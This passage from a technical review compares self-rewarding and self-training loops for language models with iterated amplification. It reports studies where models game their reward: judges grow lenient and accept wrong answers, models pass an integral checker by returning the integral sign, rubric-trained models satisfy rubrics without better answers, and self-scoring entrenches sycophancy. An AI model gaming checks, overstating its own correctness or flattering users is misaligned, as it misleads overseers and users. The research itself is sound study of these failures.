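averaged over the pairs. At the start π equals π₀, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. With β = 0.1, the value Yuan and colleagues used, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to about 0.63.

The loss depends only on which answer won. A pair with scores of 4.3 and 4.0 counts as much as one with scores of 5 and 1, so a slight bias in the judge can decide the winner of a close pair, which then gets full weight in training.

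### Two rounds on Llama 2 70B

Yuan and colleagues trained the model on its own judgements for two rounds. They count three iterations because they include the initial supervised training on human data. GPT-4 compared the model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 requests.

| Model | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo (%) | Average answer length (M₁ = 1) | Pairs ranked as people ranked them (%) |
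|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on human-written answers only | – | – | 65.1 |
| M₁, with scoring examples added | 9.9 | 1.0 | 78.7 |
| M₂ | 15.4 | 1.4 | 80.4 |
| M₃ | 20.4 | 2.3 | 81.7 |

In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, M₂ beat M₁ in 55.5% of cases, lost in 11.7%, and tied in the rest. M₃ beat M₂ by a similar margin.

The model's judging improved by three percentage points over the two rounds, although none of the new pairs contained judgements. Yuan and colleagues suggest that scoring by a rubric is a form of instruction following, so a model that follows instructions better also judges better. But the examples filtered by human rankings had already added 13.6 points before the first round.

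The answers also more than doubled in length. The researchers acknowledge that this may have contributed to the win rates, because longer answers tend to get higher ratings.

### A judge for the judgements

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) trains the model's judging directly. Llama-3-8B-Instruct writes seven answers to each request and scores each answer eleven times. It then takes the answer whose scores varied most and acts as a "meta-judge", comparing its written judgements of that answer two at a time and deciding which applied the rubric better. A program turns these decisions into chess-style ratings, and the highest- and lowest-rated judgements form another training pair. One request can take 7 calls for answers, 77 for scores and up to 110 for comparing judgements, since the meta-judge sees each pair in both orders.

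To stop answers from growing longer, the program treats answers with similar scores as equally good. It forms one group of answers near the best score and another near the worst, and a setting ρ determines how wide the groups are. If the best score is 4.8, the worst is 3.8 and ρ is 0.4, the top group runs from 4.4 to 4.8 and the bottom group from 3.8 to 4.2. The program takes the shortest answer in the top group as the preferred one and the longest in the bottom group as the rejected one. This kept the average length roughly constant over four rounds. But the researchers chose ρ by hand and changed it between rounds, so people were correcting a bias they already knew the judge had.

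The table compares the full method with self-rewarding plus length control. The win rates are estimates of how often GPT-4 would have preferred each method's answers if the answers being compared had been equally long.

| Round | Wins, self-rewarding (%) | Wins, with meta-judge (%) | Agreement with people, self-rewarding (%) | Agreement with people, with meta-judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 25.5 | 25.5 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
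| 1 | 26.9 | 27.9 | 63.0 | 57.7 |
| 2 | 30.4 | 32.7 | 64.1 | 66.6 |
| 3 | 34.9 | 35.5 | 60.2 | 63.4 |
| 4 | 35.5 | 39.4 | 61.5 | 63.0 |

Win rates rose in every round, but by the end neither model agreed with human rankings more often than before the loop. The paper's explanation is that the model's own answers had drifted away from the human-written ones in this test. On answers from the starting model, agreement with GPT-4 rose from 61.7% to 64.5% with the meta-judge and to 64.4% without one.

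The meta-judge got worse with training: when two judgements gave different scores, it chose the higher one 63% of the time at first and 98% of the time after one round. The judge learned to give higher scores, and its average for the same kind of answers rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to tell good answers from better ones. The researchers trained the judging for only the first two rounds.

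One way around this is to train a judge on pairs whose better answer is known in advance. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, *Self-Taught Evaluators* constructs a worse answer to each request and keeps the model's reasoning only when the model picks the better answer. The judge can then learn only about the kinds of flaw that this method puts into the worse answers.

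### Grades from another model

A win rate on AlpacaEval 2 measures how often GPT-4 prefers one model's answers to another's. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), correcting for length raises the correlation between the AlpacaEval ranking and Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, from 0.93 to 0.98. But a benchmark that ranks models well in general may still misrank a model trained on a language model's judgements. If Llama and GPT-4 both rate confident answers more highly, training Llama on its own judgements will also raise its win rate, whether or not people like the answers more. In the original experiment, Yuan and colleagues also used Claude 2's comparisons to decide when to stop each round of training.

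The length correction is also incomplete. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29% just by changing the answer length requested in its instructions. The meta-judge's four-point advantage in the last round is smaller than that six-point range, but length probably doesn't explain the advantage, because the two models' answers were about equally long.

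The human evaluation of self-rewarding was encouraging but small. Three of the researchers compared answers to 50 requests without knowing which model had written them, and later models beat the supervised baseline by larger margins. Tests with answer keys showed little or no benefit. From M₁ to M₃, scores fell from 60.3% to 57.7% on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, and from 57.5% to 53.1% on the harder ARC science questions. The score on MMLU, a broad exam test, stayed at about 69%. The training requests were mostly unlike these questions, so the results are compatible with the gains in ordinary conversation. They also fit the researchers' view that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has.

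### An overseer that changes with the model

Apart from its use of human data at the start, self-rewarding training meets four of the five conditions for an experiment on iterated amplification. It doesn't meet the difficulty condition, because people can answer and judge ordinary requests themselves.

The conditions don't require splitting a question into subquestions, and here the model instead uses the extra calls to write whole answers and score them. If all four answers contain the same mistake, choosing the best one can't remove it, whereas answering two easier subquestions might lead the model to an answer it would never have given directly. The selected answers may also not be much better than ordinary ones. When Yuan and colleagues trained the model to imitate 11,254 answers that it had given a perfect score, it did no better than the supervised baseline. The 2018 models learned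 by imitating amplified answers, but here only training on the contrast between preferred and rejected answers helped.

The overseer also differs. In the 2018 work, H was a program with fixed rules. In self-rewarding training, people write the rubric, but the model being trained decides what counts as useful or expert, and its interpretation can change in every round. The formula behind DPO shows how a fixed bias could build up. Suppose the judge always gives a long answer a reward δ higher than an equally good short one, and each round reaches the optimum with the previous model as π₀. Each round then multiplies the odds of a long answer by exp(δ/β). If that factor is 1.5, the odds grow by a factor of about 3.4 over three rounds.

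Model judges tend to favour their own answers, which *Beyond the Surface* (2025) calls self-preference bias. This may matter less in self-rewarding, because the model wrote both of the answers it compares and a general bonus for its own writing would cancel out. A preference for particular habits, such as long lists or agreement with the user, would still bias its choice between them.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested how training on self-scored answers affects a model's tendency to agree with users. They first trained models to be sycophantic, so that a model might confirm a user's false claim that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8. They then had each model score its own answers and trained it on the answers with the scores attached. This procedure was simpler than Yuan and colleagues' loop, with one answer per request and no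 pairs. Afterward, the models confirmed false claims 6 percentage points more often on average. Training on answers without scoring or selection left the rate almost unchanged. Using an external reward model also made sycophancy worse, so replacing the self-judge with another model may not solve the problem. Across the methods they tested, sycophancy increased greatly in a base Llama model but hardly at all in the version already trained on human feedback.

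### Whether judging keeps up with answering

Defenders of self-rewarding argue that a model becomes a better judge as it becomes more capable. *RLSR* (2025) calls this a "virtuous cycle", but lists preventing reward hacking, in which a model earns high rewards without doing the task well, as a remaining challenge. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers theoretical guarantees, but for a different reward, the probability that the model assigns to an answer. These guarantees don't show that scores from a written rubric will improve.

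Several experiments at least partly support the defence. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned nearly as well from its own judgements as from those of models with 7 to 30 billion. *ACE-RL* (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write long texts, using the model's own checks of whether each text met a list of constraints. It scored 81.8 on a writing benchmark, compared with 79.7 when an 8-billion-parameter judge gave an overall grade instead. Because the two methods differed in the form of the judgement as well as the judge, the higher score may be due to the list of constraints. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) likewise found that rubrics made every judge it tested harder to fool with length, formatting or tone.

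The link between accurate judging and improvement is weaker than the defence assumes. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a programming model's judgements agreed somewhat less with a separate model's late in training, but its results kept improving. The programming model compared only programs that had already passed every test, so a poor judgement could do limited harm. *S3Gym* (2026) compared the scores that models gave their own moves in games with the true rewards, and found that accurate judging hardly predicted which models would improve.

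Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, gives the clearest case of failure. Qwen3-4B answered GSM8K problems, judged its own answers, and was trained by DPO to prefer those it had accepted as correct. Zhou measured true accuracy with an answer key that was not used in this training. The share of answers the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou used the answer key as the reward instead, accuracy rose by three points and the judge did not become more lenient, so the fault lay in the model's judgements rather than in DPO.

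Judges that had no part in the training were fooled too.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training (%) | Wrong answers accepted after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65.1 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9 | 76.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 56.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4 | 91.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all three accepting | 43.8 | 55.2 |

Zhou had kept accuracy low on purpose by preventing the model from reasoning at length before it answered. If a is the model's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and m the share of right answers that it rejects, then the acceptance rate exceeds the accuracy by

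(1 − a)f − am ≤ 1 − a.

If the model's accuracy is 20%, the judge can overstate it by up to 80 points, but if it is 90%, the judge can overstate it by at most 10. When the model could reason before answering, its accuracy was 84% before training, and the judge overstated it by about 9 points after training. A training loop that looks safe on easy questions may therefore fail on hard ones.

Other studies find that models are too lenient when judging their own answers, and that more careful judging can help. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025), most errors in the rewards a model gave itself came from accepting wrong answers, which did more damage than rejecting right ones. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used separate judge models and had a much larger model check the results. Models trained with judges that reasoned before scoring improved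 by the larger model's standard, while those trained with judges that didn't reason learned to exploit their judges.

In Zhou's experiment, a judge told to recompute the answer still accepted 72% of wrong answers. Making it write down its own answer before comparing the two cut this to 1.2%. When Zhou trained the model with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the model's answer, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, though the model's accuracy didn't improve.

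The remedy worked because the judge could solve 93% of the problems when allowed to reason. A judge that solves each problem independently and accepts only exact matches can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so the share of wrong answers it accepts is at most its own error rate. For a judge that solves 30% of the problems, that limit is 70%. In a programming test, the smallest judge became less reliable when it wrote its own solution first. Like voting, the method needs answers that a program can match exactly, which rules out open-ended tasks such as designing a transit system.

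## Self-training on answers that pass an external check

The answer key in Zhou's experiment is an external check, and the largest gains from repeated self-training have come from loops that have one. In these loops, a game program trains on moves it found by search, or a language model trains on its own solutions to problems with known answers. The loops alternate between slow and fast answers much as iterated amplification does. But the rules of the game or the answer key determine what counts as a good answer, so the loops don't meet the condition that the training target must not come from an external check.

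### Expert iteration and AlphaZero

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, introduced expert iteration with the board game Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with stones. The "apprentice" is a neural network that chooses a move without looking ahead. The "expert" is a search program that simulates many continuations from a position and uses the apprentice's preferences to decide which to explore. Each round has three steps:

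1. The apprentice plays against itself to produce a set of positions.
2. The expert searches from each position and records how often it tried each move.
3. The researchers train a new apprentice to predict these frequencies, and the new apprentice guides the next search.

If n(s) is the number of simulations from position s, and n(s, a) is the number that started with move a, the apprentice's move probabilities π minimize

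−Σₐ [n(s, a)/n(s)] log π(a | s).

The search spends more simulations on moves that have led to wins, and the rules of Hex determine who has won. If 6,000 of 10,000 simulations start with one move and 4,000 with another, the apprentice network learns to give those moves probabilities of 60% and 40%. Training on these frequencies instead of only the most explored move made the network 50 points stronger on the Elo rating scale, enough to win about 57% of games between the two versions.

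The apprentice also made the search much better. A search guided by a trained network won 97% of games against the same search without one, while doubling the simulations in the unguided search gave it a win rate of only 56%. Later apprentices, playing without search, comfortably beat experts from earlier in training.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied the same idea on a much larger scale. Their program, AlphaZero, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from random play. Its network outputs move probabilities p and an estimate v of the game's result, and training minimizes

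(z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖².

Here πₐ is the probability that the search gives to move a, z is the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss), and the last term keeps the network's weights θ small. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training on thousands of specialized chips. The fully trained version lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish.

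AlphaZero's search uses the network's value estimate, v, to evaluate positions, so it depends partly on the network's own judgement, as self-rewarding language models do. But the game's result, z, keeps correcting that judgement. If the network gives a position a value of 0.8 and then loses the game, the first term of the loss function is (−1 − 0.8)² = 3.24. A self-rewarding language model that scores its own long answers too highly gets no such correction.

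### Keeping the samples that reach the right answer

With language models, researchers have often replaced the search through moves with repeated attempts at a question. In *STaR* ("Self-Taught Reasoner"), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, write out its reasoning and an answer for each training question. A program kept the reasoning only if the answer was correct. The researchers then trained the original model on what the program had kept, had the new model attempt the questions again, and repeated the process until accuracy stopped rising.

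When the model got a question wrong, it was given the correct answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led to it. The hint was removed before training, as if the model had found the answer unaided. This is a form of context distillation in which the extra context includes the correct answer.

On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-J scored 60.0% after training on answers alone, 68.8% with STaR, and 72.5% when STaR included the hints. A GPT-3 model thirty times larger, trained on answers alone, scored 73.0%. On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, STaR reached only 10.7%, compared with 5.8% for training on answers alone.

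Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, left out the hints and sampled more solutions. Their method, ReST-EM, drew 32 solutions to each mathematics problem and 64 to each programming problem from PaLM 2, a family of Google models. A program kept up to ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems wouldn't dominate the training data. After three rounds, the larger model reached 41.9% on MATH, a set of competition problems. A single round with three times as many samples reached 40.3%, so repeating the loop helped a little. The model also learned more from its own correct solutions than from human-written ones, even with one solution per question.

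### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek reports training a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, without any human-written solutions. The model attempts each question 16 times. A program rewards correct final answers, which it checks against a known answer in mathematics or with tests in programming, and adds a reward for following the required format. It then compares each attempt's reward rᵢ with the rest of its group:

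Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group)/(standard deviation of the group).

Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If one attempt out of 16 is right and they all follow the format, the right one has an A of nearly 4 and each wrong one has about −0.25. The model therefore also learns from failed attempts, which STaR discards. But if all 16 fail in the same way, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

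The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also became much longer as it learned to check its work and try other approaches. Distillation in iterated amplification does the opposite, training a model to answer in one direct call.

DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning because it had found that models learn to exploit them during large-scale training. It did use reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, where no program could check the answers, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on these rewards could lead to reward hacking.

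### Three rules for choosing the target

Expert iteration, filtered self-training and iterated amplification all produce a target from the current model, but by different rules.

| Method | Target | Rule in words | What defines a good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration | n(s, a)/n(s) | Prefer the moves that a search finds best | The result of the game |
| STaR and ReST-EM | q(y given x) ∝ r(x, y) p(y given x) | Keep the model's samples that a checker accepts | An answer key or a set of tests |
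| Iterated amplification | A = H(Q, X(Q₁), …, X(Qₖ)) | Combine the model's answers to subquestions | The overseer's way of splitting and combining |

In the second row, p is the current model's probability of writing y, r is 1 if the checker accepts y and 0 if it doesn't, and q is the distribution the next model learns from. ReST-EM uses this rule. STaR makes one attempt per question instead of drawing many samples, and its hints change p for questions the model first got wrong.

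Suppose a model is asked for 384 × 19 and answers 7,296 with a probability of 20%, 7,286 with 50% and 7,196 with 30%. A checker that compares answers with the known product accepts only 7,296, so all the training examples for this question are correct, although the model usually gets it wrong. This works without anyone knowing how to split the problem. Iterated amplification can be used when the product is unknown, but the accuracy of its target depends on the split and the partial products, so an error like the earlier 1,586 for 84 × 19 can make the target wrong.

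Christiano and colleagues make a similar point with the example of comparing two transit designs. If an external measure of quality existed, no person would need to propose subquestions about cost or usefulness, because an AI could search for whatever predictor worked best.

### What the filter misses and lets through

A filter can only keep correct answers that the model already produces some of the time. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

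1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts. If the chance per attempt is 0.1%, that falls to 3%. Singh and colleagues had 7,500 training problems from MATH, and their model found a correct solution to only about 5,000 of them.

Training on easier problems can raise p on harder ones. In Zelikman and colleagues' addition experiment without hints, the model generally learned to add numbers of a given length only after it had learned to add numbers one digit shorter. The loop still needs problems at every intermediate level of difficulty, and it stops improving the model when the model can't solve any new ones. With GPT-2, an older and smaller model, the loop failed to start even on addition.

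A filter that checks only the final answer also keeps bad reasoning that happens to reach it. If a fraction s of the model's attempts use sound reasoning and reach the right answer, and the rest reach it by luck with probability g, then the share of accepted attempts with unsound reasoning is

(1 − s)g/[s + (1 − s)g].

Suppose 30% of a model's attempts use sound reasoning (s), and the rest have a 20% chance of reaching the right answer by luck (g), as with a random guess among five choices. Nearly a third of the accepted reasoning is then unsound. If the chance of a lucky answer is only 1%, as it might be when the answer is a number, the share falls to about 2%.

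Zelikman and colleagues saw this on CommonsenseQA, where the model sometimes restated a property from the question and asserted that the chosen answer had it, without saying why. When they sampled more randomly to get more correct answers, the working for addition problems became meaningless and learning stalled. Singh and colleagues left out hints because supplying the correct answer as a hint produced many more solutions with right answers but wrong reasoning. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a newer remedy, a rubric that penalizes spurious steps in mathematical reasoning that a right-or-wrong reward would accept.

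### LADDER and easier versions of a problem

Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025), in *LADDER*, trained models to solve hard integrals by practising on easier variants. They describe this as recursive problem decomposition, which makes it sound like iterated amplification. The model writes variants of an integral, then variants of those, up to three levels down. Reinforcement learning trains it to solve them, and a numerical check supplies the reward. The check picks five random points, integrates the original function over a short interval around each, and accepts an answer that agrees to within 1%.

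Llama 3.2 3B improved from 1% to 82% on 100 university-level integrals after training on about 5,000 easier variants of ten problems. With reinforcement learning on the ten problems alone, its accuracy never exceeded 3% and then fell to zero. This shows that the variants were needed, but because they also provided about 500 times as many problems, it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from their being easier.

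The model does not use the answers to the variants to solve the original problem. In one of the paper's examples, the problems are:

1. The original problem, ∫(x² + 1)/(x⁴ + 2x² + 1) dx
2. Its first variant, ∫x²/(x⁴ + 1) dx
3. A variant of that variant, ∫1/(x² + 1) dx

The original denominator equals (x² + 1)², so the original problem simplifies to the third integral on the list. The first variant is harder than the original, since its solution combines logarithms and inverse tangents. Such a variant could still be useful for practice because the checker grades each answer separately, but an overseer could not use its answer to build the original one. Simonds and Yoshiyama acknowledge that many variants turned out harder than intended.

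Models could exploit even this checker. In early runs, they sometimes returned the integral sign itself, which passed the numerical test without solving anything, so the researchers added filters against such answers.

The researchers also tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 20 questions from the 2025 MIT Integration Bee and let it train during the test. Ordinary LADDER training had already raised its score from 50% to 73%. For each remaining question, the model practised on about 800 variants, and the researchers counted the question as solved if any attempt at it during practice passed the check. This raised the score to 90%. OpenAI's o1 scored 80%, but it had no checker, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

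### Proofs built from lemmas

A closer case is a system that splits a theorem into lemmas (smaller statements that help to prove it) and verifies each part with a proof checker such as Lean. Zelikman and colleagues note that researchers had already applied expert iteration to proofs in Lean by 2022. Simonds and Yoshiyama suggest using Lean to extend their method.

To prove that n³ − n is always divisible by 6, for instance, a model could propose two lemmas: that n³ − n is divisible by 2 and that it is divisible by 3. Copies of the model could prove the lemmas, and a final step could combine them. This is full decomposition, and training a model to write the whole proof directly would be distillation.

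Suppose the model instead proposes the lemma that n³ − n is always divisible by 12. The lemma implies the theorem, so the combining step passes the check. But the lemma is false (n = 2 gives 6), so the checker will reject every attempted proof of it. The mistake never reaches the training data, unlike the wrong partial product 1,586. The checker sets the goal even though the model chooses the decomposition, so success would show only that the model can find useful lemmas. A person would still have to make sure that the formal theorem meant what they intended.

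### Tasks with partial checks or none

For many tasks, a program can check part of an answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes hybrid verifiers that might run a program's tests and then use a learned model to judge its style or safety. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to questions about images. Each question has its own list of criteria. Where possible, a language model extracts the relevant part of the answer and a fixed program checks it. Another model judges the remaining criteria. Across 15 benchmarks, this training raised the average score of a 30-billion-parameter model by 4.7 points, more than training on checkable answers alone did.

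A hybrid loop is closer to iterated amplification when more of its reward depends on judgement. If people write the criteria, they help define the task, as they do in Constitutional AI. The judged part of the reward can fail in the same ways as model judges, even if the checked part remains reliable.

Some methods called "verifier-free" still depend on an answer key. *DARL* (2026) describes one, RLPR, that rewards reasoning according to how likely the model is to write the known correct answer after it. RLPR therefore doesn't need a program that can recognize a correct answer in different words.

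*SARL* (2026) uses no labels and rewards the structure of the model's reasoning instead of its answer. After training on open-ended questions, a model's score on WildBench, a benchmark of varied user requests, rose from 29.91 to 40.26 with one reinforcement learning algorithm and to 39.01 with another. The improvement is large, but well-structured reasoning can still lead to a bad conclusion, which the reward cannot detect.

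Rubrics have become a common substitute for checkers because an open-ended request can have several good answers, each meeting different parts of it, as *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) explains. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* reports a study in which rewarding a model for matching known answers on closed questions and for its rubric scores on open ones worked better than using either reward alone.

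But a model can learn to satisfy the rubric without giving better answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested whether a stronger grader would prevent this. Even with a stronger grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges who didn't use it preferred the model from before training. The judges without a rubric may have had their own biases, but the disagreement suggests that better grading can't make up for what a rubric leaves out.

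### The case for counting checked loops as evidence

Christiano and colleagues call iterated amplification "very similar" to expert iteration. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) classifies expert iteration as approximate policy iteration, an established family of methods that repeatedly improve on the current way of acting and train towards the improvement. Iterated amplification improves on the model in a different way but follows the same cycle. A defender of iterated amplification could therefore argue that self-training with an external check already tests its bootstrapping half, in which a model learns from a slower procedure built around it and then improves that procedure.

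According to Anthony and colleagues, how fast the cycle learns depends on how much better the expert is than the apprentice and how closely the next apprentice matches the expert. Both factors also apply to iterated amplification. Their results and AlphaZero's support the claim that a network can learn to do without search what earlier versions needed search to do. They also show that training can be stable even when the target changes with the model, and that improvement can start from random play.

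ReST-EM gives weaker support for distillation. Its slow procedure samples many solutions and uses a checker to pick a correct one. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the trained model may still succeed less often with one attempt than with many, in which case some of the benefit of the slow procedure has not been distilled.

None of these loops tests whether bootstrapping works when the only protection against errors is how the overseer combines answers. Zhou's comparison of an answer key with the model's own judgements suggests that removing the external check can matter a great deal. A similar comparison for iterated amplification would run one loop twice on the same decompositions, once with a checker that removes wrong targets and once without.

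## What happens when the loop is repeated

With or without an external check, the model improves as long as amplification adds more accuracy than imperfect distillation loses. Progress stops when the two amounts are equal.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, write this balance as an inequality for models that filter their own answers. Let J(fₜ) be the average accuracy of the model after t rounds. The generation-verification gap, gapₜ, is the rise in accuracy when the model's own verdicts decide which of its answers to keep. If the distilled model's accuracy differs from that of the kept answers by at most ε, then

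J(fₜ₊₁) − J(fₜ) ≥ gapₜ − ε.

For example, if a model is right 60% of the time and the answers it accepts are right 64% of the time, the gap is four percentage points. With a distillation error of one point, the next model gains at least three points. Whether the loop continues depends on how the gap then changes.

### A majority vote, repeated

Suppose a model answers two-option questions, and amplification takes the majority of five independent answers. On seven tenths of the questions the model is right 60% of the time, and on the rest it is right 40% of the time, so its average accuracy is 54%. If the model gets a question right with probability p, the vote gets it right with probability

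m(p) = p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)².

This gives m(0.6) ≈ 0.683 and m(0.4) ≈ 0.317, so voting raises accuracy on the first group of questions and lowers it on the second. The table assumes perfect distillation, in which one call to the new model is right as often as the vote was.

| Round | First group (%) | Second group (%) | Average accuracy (%) | Right at least once in five attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
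| 0 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 54.0 | 97.0 |
| 1 | 68.3 | 31.7 | 57.3 | 95.3 |
| 2 | 81.3 | 18.7 | 62.5 | 89.3 |
| 3 | 95.2 | 4.8 | 68.1 | 76.6 |
| 4 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 70.0 | 70.2 |

Average accuracy approaches 70%, the share of questions that the model already got right more often than not. It can't go higher because the loop reinforces wrong answers as well as right ones. The gains in the four rounds are about 3, 5, 6 and 2 points, so a researcher who stopped after the third round would see the gains growing and miss the slowdown in the fourth. The model also becomes less likely to produce at least one right answer in five attempts, even as it becomes more accurate on a single attempt.

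Imperfect distillation lowers the accuracy that repeated rounds can reach. If the new model randomly reverses a fraction e of the vote's answers, each round changes p to e + (1 − 2e)m(p). With e = 5%, average accuracy settles at about 68%. If e is above about 23%, distillation loses more accuracy than the vote gains, even on the first group, and average accuracy gradually falls to 50%.

The 70% ceiling comes from voting and doesn't apply to every kind of amplification. An overseer could instead split a question from the second group into two subquestions, each of which the model gets right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, both answers would be right 81% of the time, and further rounds would improve the model on that question. In the 2018 puzzles, lookups brought correct facts into every round, which let accuracy spread from shallow questions to deep ones. Most later experiments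 with many rounds have used voting, filtering or self-scoring, so they test a form of amplification that is more likely to stall.

### How fast the gap closes

Song and colleagues measured the gap over repeated rounds in Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models answered GSM8K problems, reasoned about whether each answer was correct, and trained on the ones they accepted. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate in small and large models.

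A larger gap at the start did not make progress last longer. When the 7-billion-parameter model reasoned before judging, the gap started at 4.1 points. When it judged without reasoning, and the researchers kept the answers it considered most likely to be correct, the gap started at 7.2 points but fell almost to zero after one round. Judging without reasoning immediately pushed the model to an extreme on each question, whereas judging with reasoning slightly improved its performance on most questions.

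Two of the models gained more accuracy in the first round than the gap could account for. They had learned to write their answers in the format the scoring program required. Anyone who compared only the scores before and after training would have mistaken this for better reasoning.

As in the voting example, the models became less likely to solve a problem at least once in many attempts. This decline disappeared when Song and colleagues filtered the 7-billion-parameter model's answers against the correct ones, but not when they used the 72-billion-parameter model as the judge. Even a stronger judge accepts some wrong answers, and the model being trained can converge on those.

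On factual questions, the gap was below one point for every model from the start, since a model that lacks a fact can't check it either. On small sudoku puzzles, only the largest models benefited from filtering, although checking a finished sudoku is much easier than solving one. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering its answers by its own verdicts raised this by 17 points, while the smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing.

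The gap might stay open if the model got better at checking as it got better at answering. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) argues this for a loop in which a "teacher", a moving average of the model's recent weights, writes the problems, checks them and supplies the training targets. A better teacher should do all three jobs better in the next round. But when Song and colleagues paired different models as answerer and judge, a more capable judge widened the gap, while a more capable answerer narrowed it because its mistakes were harder to spot. A model that improves in both roles therefore pushes the gap in both directions, and in their experiments with repeated rounds, the gap still closed.

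### Sharpening what the model already knows

A model that trains only on its own outputs receives no new information about the world, so it may seem strange that it improves at all. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain the improvement as "sharpening". A model may recognize a good answer more easily than it can produce one, in which case it contains knowledge that its ordinary answers don't show. Self-training moves probability towards the answers that the model itself rates highly:

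π̂(x) ≈ argmax_y r(y | x; π₀),

where π₀ is the starting model and r is a score that comes from π₀ alone. The gain is one of computation. Finding the best-rated answer may take many samples, and training lets the model produce it in one.

In the simplest version of the theory, r is the logarithm of the probability that π₀ gives to the whole answer. Reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength β for moving away from π₀ then leads to

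π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(1 + 1/β).

With β = 1, this squares the probabilities and rescales them. If the starting model gives two answers 60% and 40%, the sharpened one gives them about 69% and 31%, whether or not the more likely answer is correct. Sharpening therefore helps only when the answers the model rates as more probable tend to be correct. Huang, Block and colleagues tested this across six tasks and seven models. They sampled 50 answers to each question and picked the one to which the model gave the highest probability. This pick was often better than the model's ordinary answer, and training on such picks also improved the models on which they tried it.

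In their theory, training on the best of several samples, like filtering with an answer key, works only if π₀ already produces good answers often enough, a condition called coverage. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can in principle avoid this requirement.

Iterated amplification can escape the limit on new information if the overseer contributes some. Each of the overseer's decisions about how to split a question or combine the answers is information the model may lack. If the model also takes over these decisions, the loop loses this source of information and comes closer to sharpening.

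Distillation can sometimes improve accuracy instead of reducing it. In *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation*, Pareek, Du and Oh (2024) studied linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from d inputs. They repeatedly trained a new model using the previous model's predictions, without any amplification. Several steps of this could reduce the avoidable part of the error by a factor as large as d compared with a single step. On real datasets, the total error fell by up to 47%. A student that smooths out noise can therefore be more accurate than its teacher, as X was in Möhn's test with an error-prone overseer. But these repeated steps only make better use of one fixed dataset and don't move the model on to harder questions.

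The result also depends on how much outside data enters each round. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) analyses a simple language model that learns each round from a mixture of true data and its own output. The model can collapse, its error can settle near or below the starting level, or its error can fall to zero in the limit.

### Runs of four rounds or more

Many of the experiments described so far stopped after two or three rounds. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) ran more rounds with three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models first trained on the correct solutions in each dataset. In later rounds they wrote 50 answers to each question, and the researchers used an answer key to separate right from wrong. In some runs the models trained to imitate the right answers, in some they trained by DPO on pairs of right and wrong answers, and in others they alternated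 between the two methods.

Accuracy generally rose at first, then levelled off or dipped after four or five rounds. The best result for Mistral-7B on GSM8K was 72.8%, up from 61.8% after the initial training. To test whether the later versions could solve new problems, the researchers gave the first-round model up to 64 attempts at each question that only the later versions had got right. It solved nearly all of them at least once.

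For GSM8K, where answers are numbers, this result suggests that training mostly made correct answers more frequent. It is much weaker evidence for CommonsenseQA, because a model guessing randomly among five options will almost always pick the right one at least once in 64 attempts.

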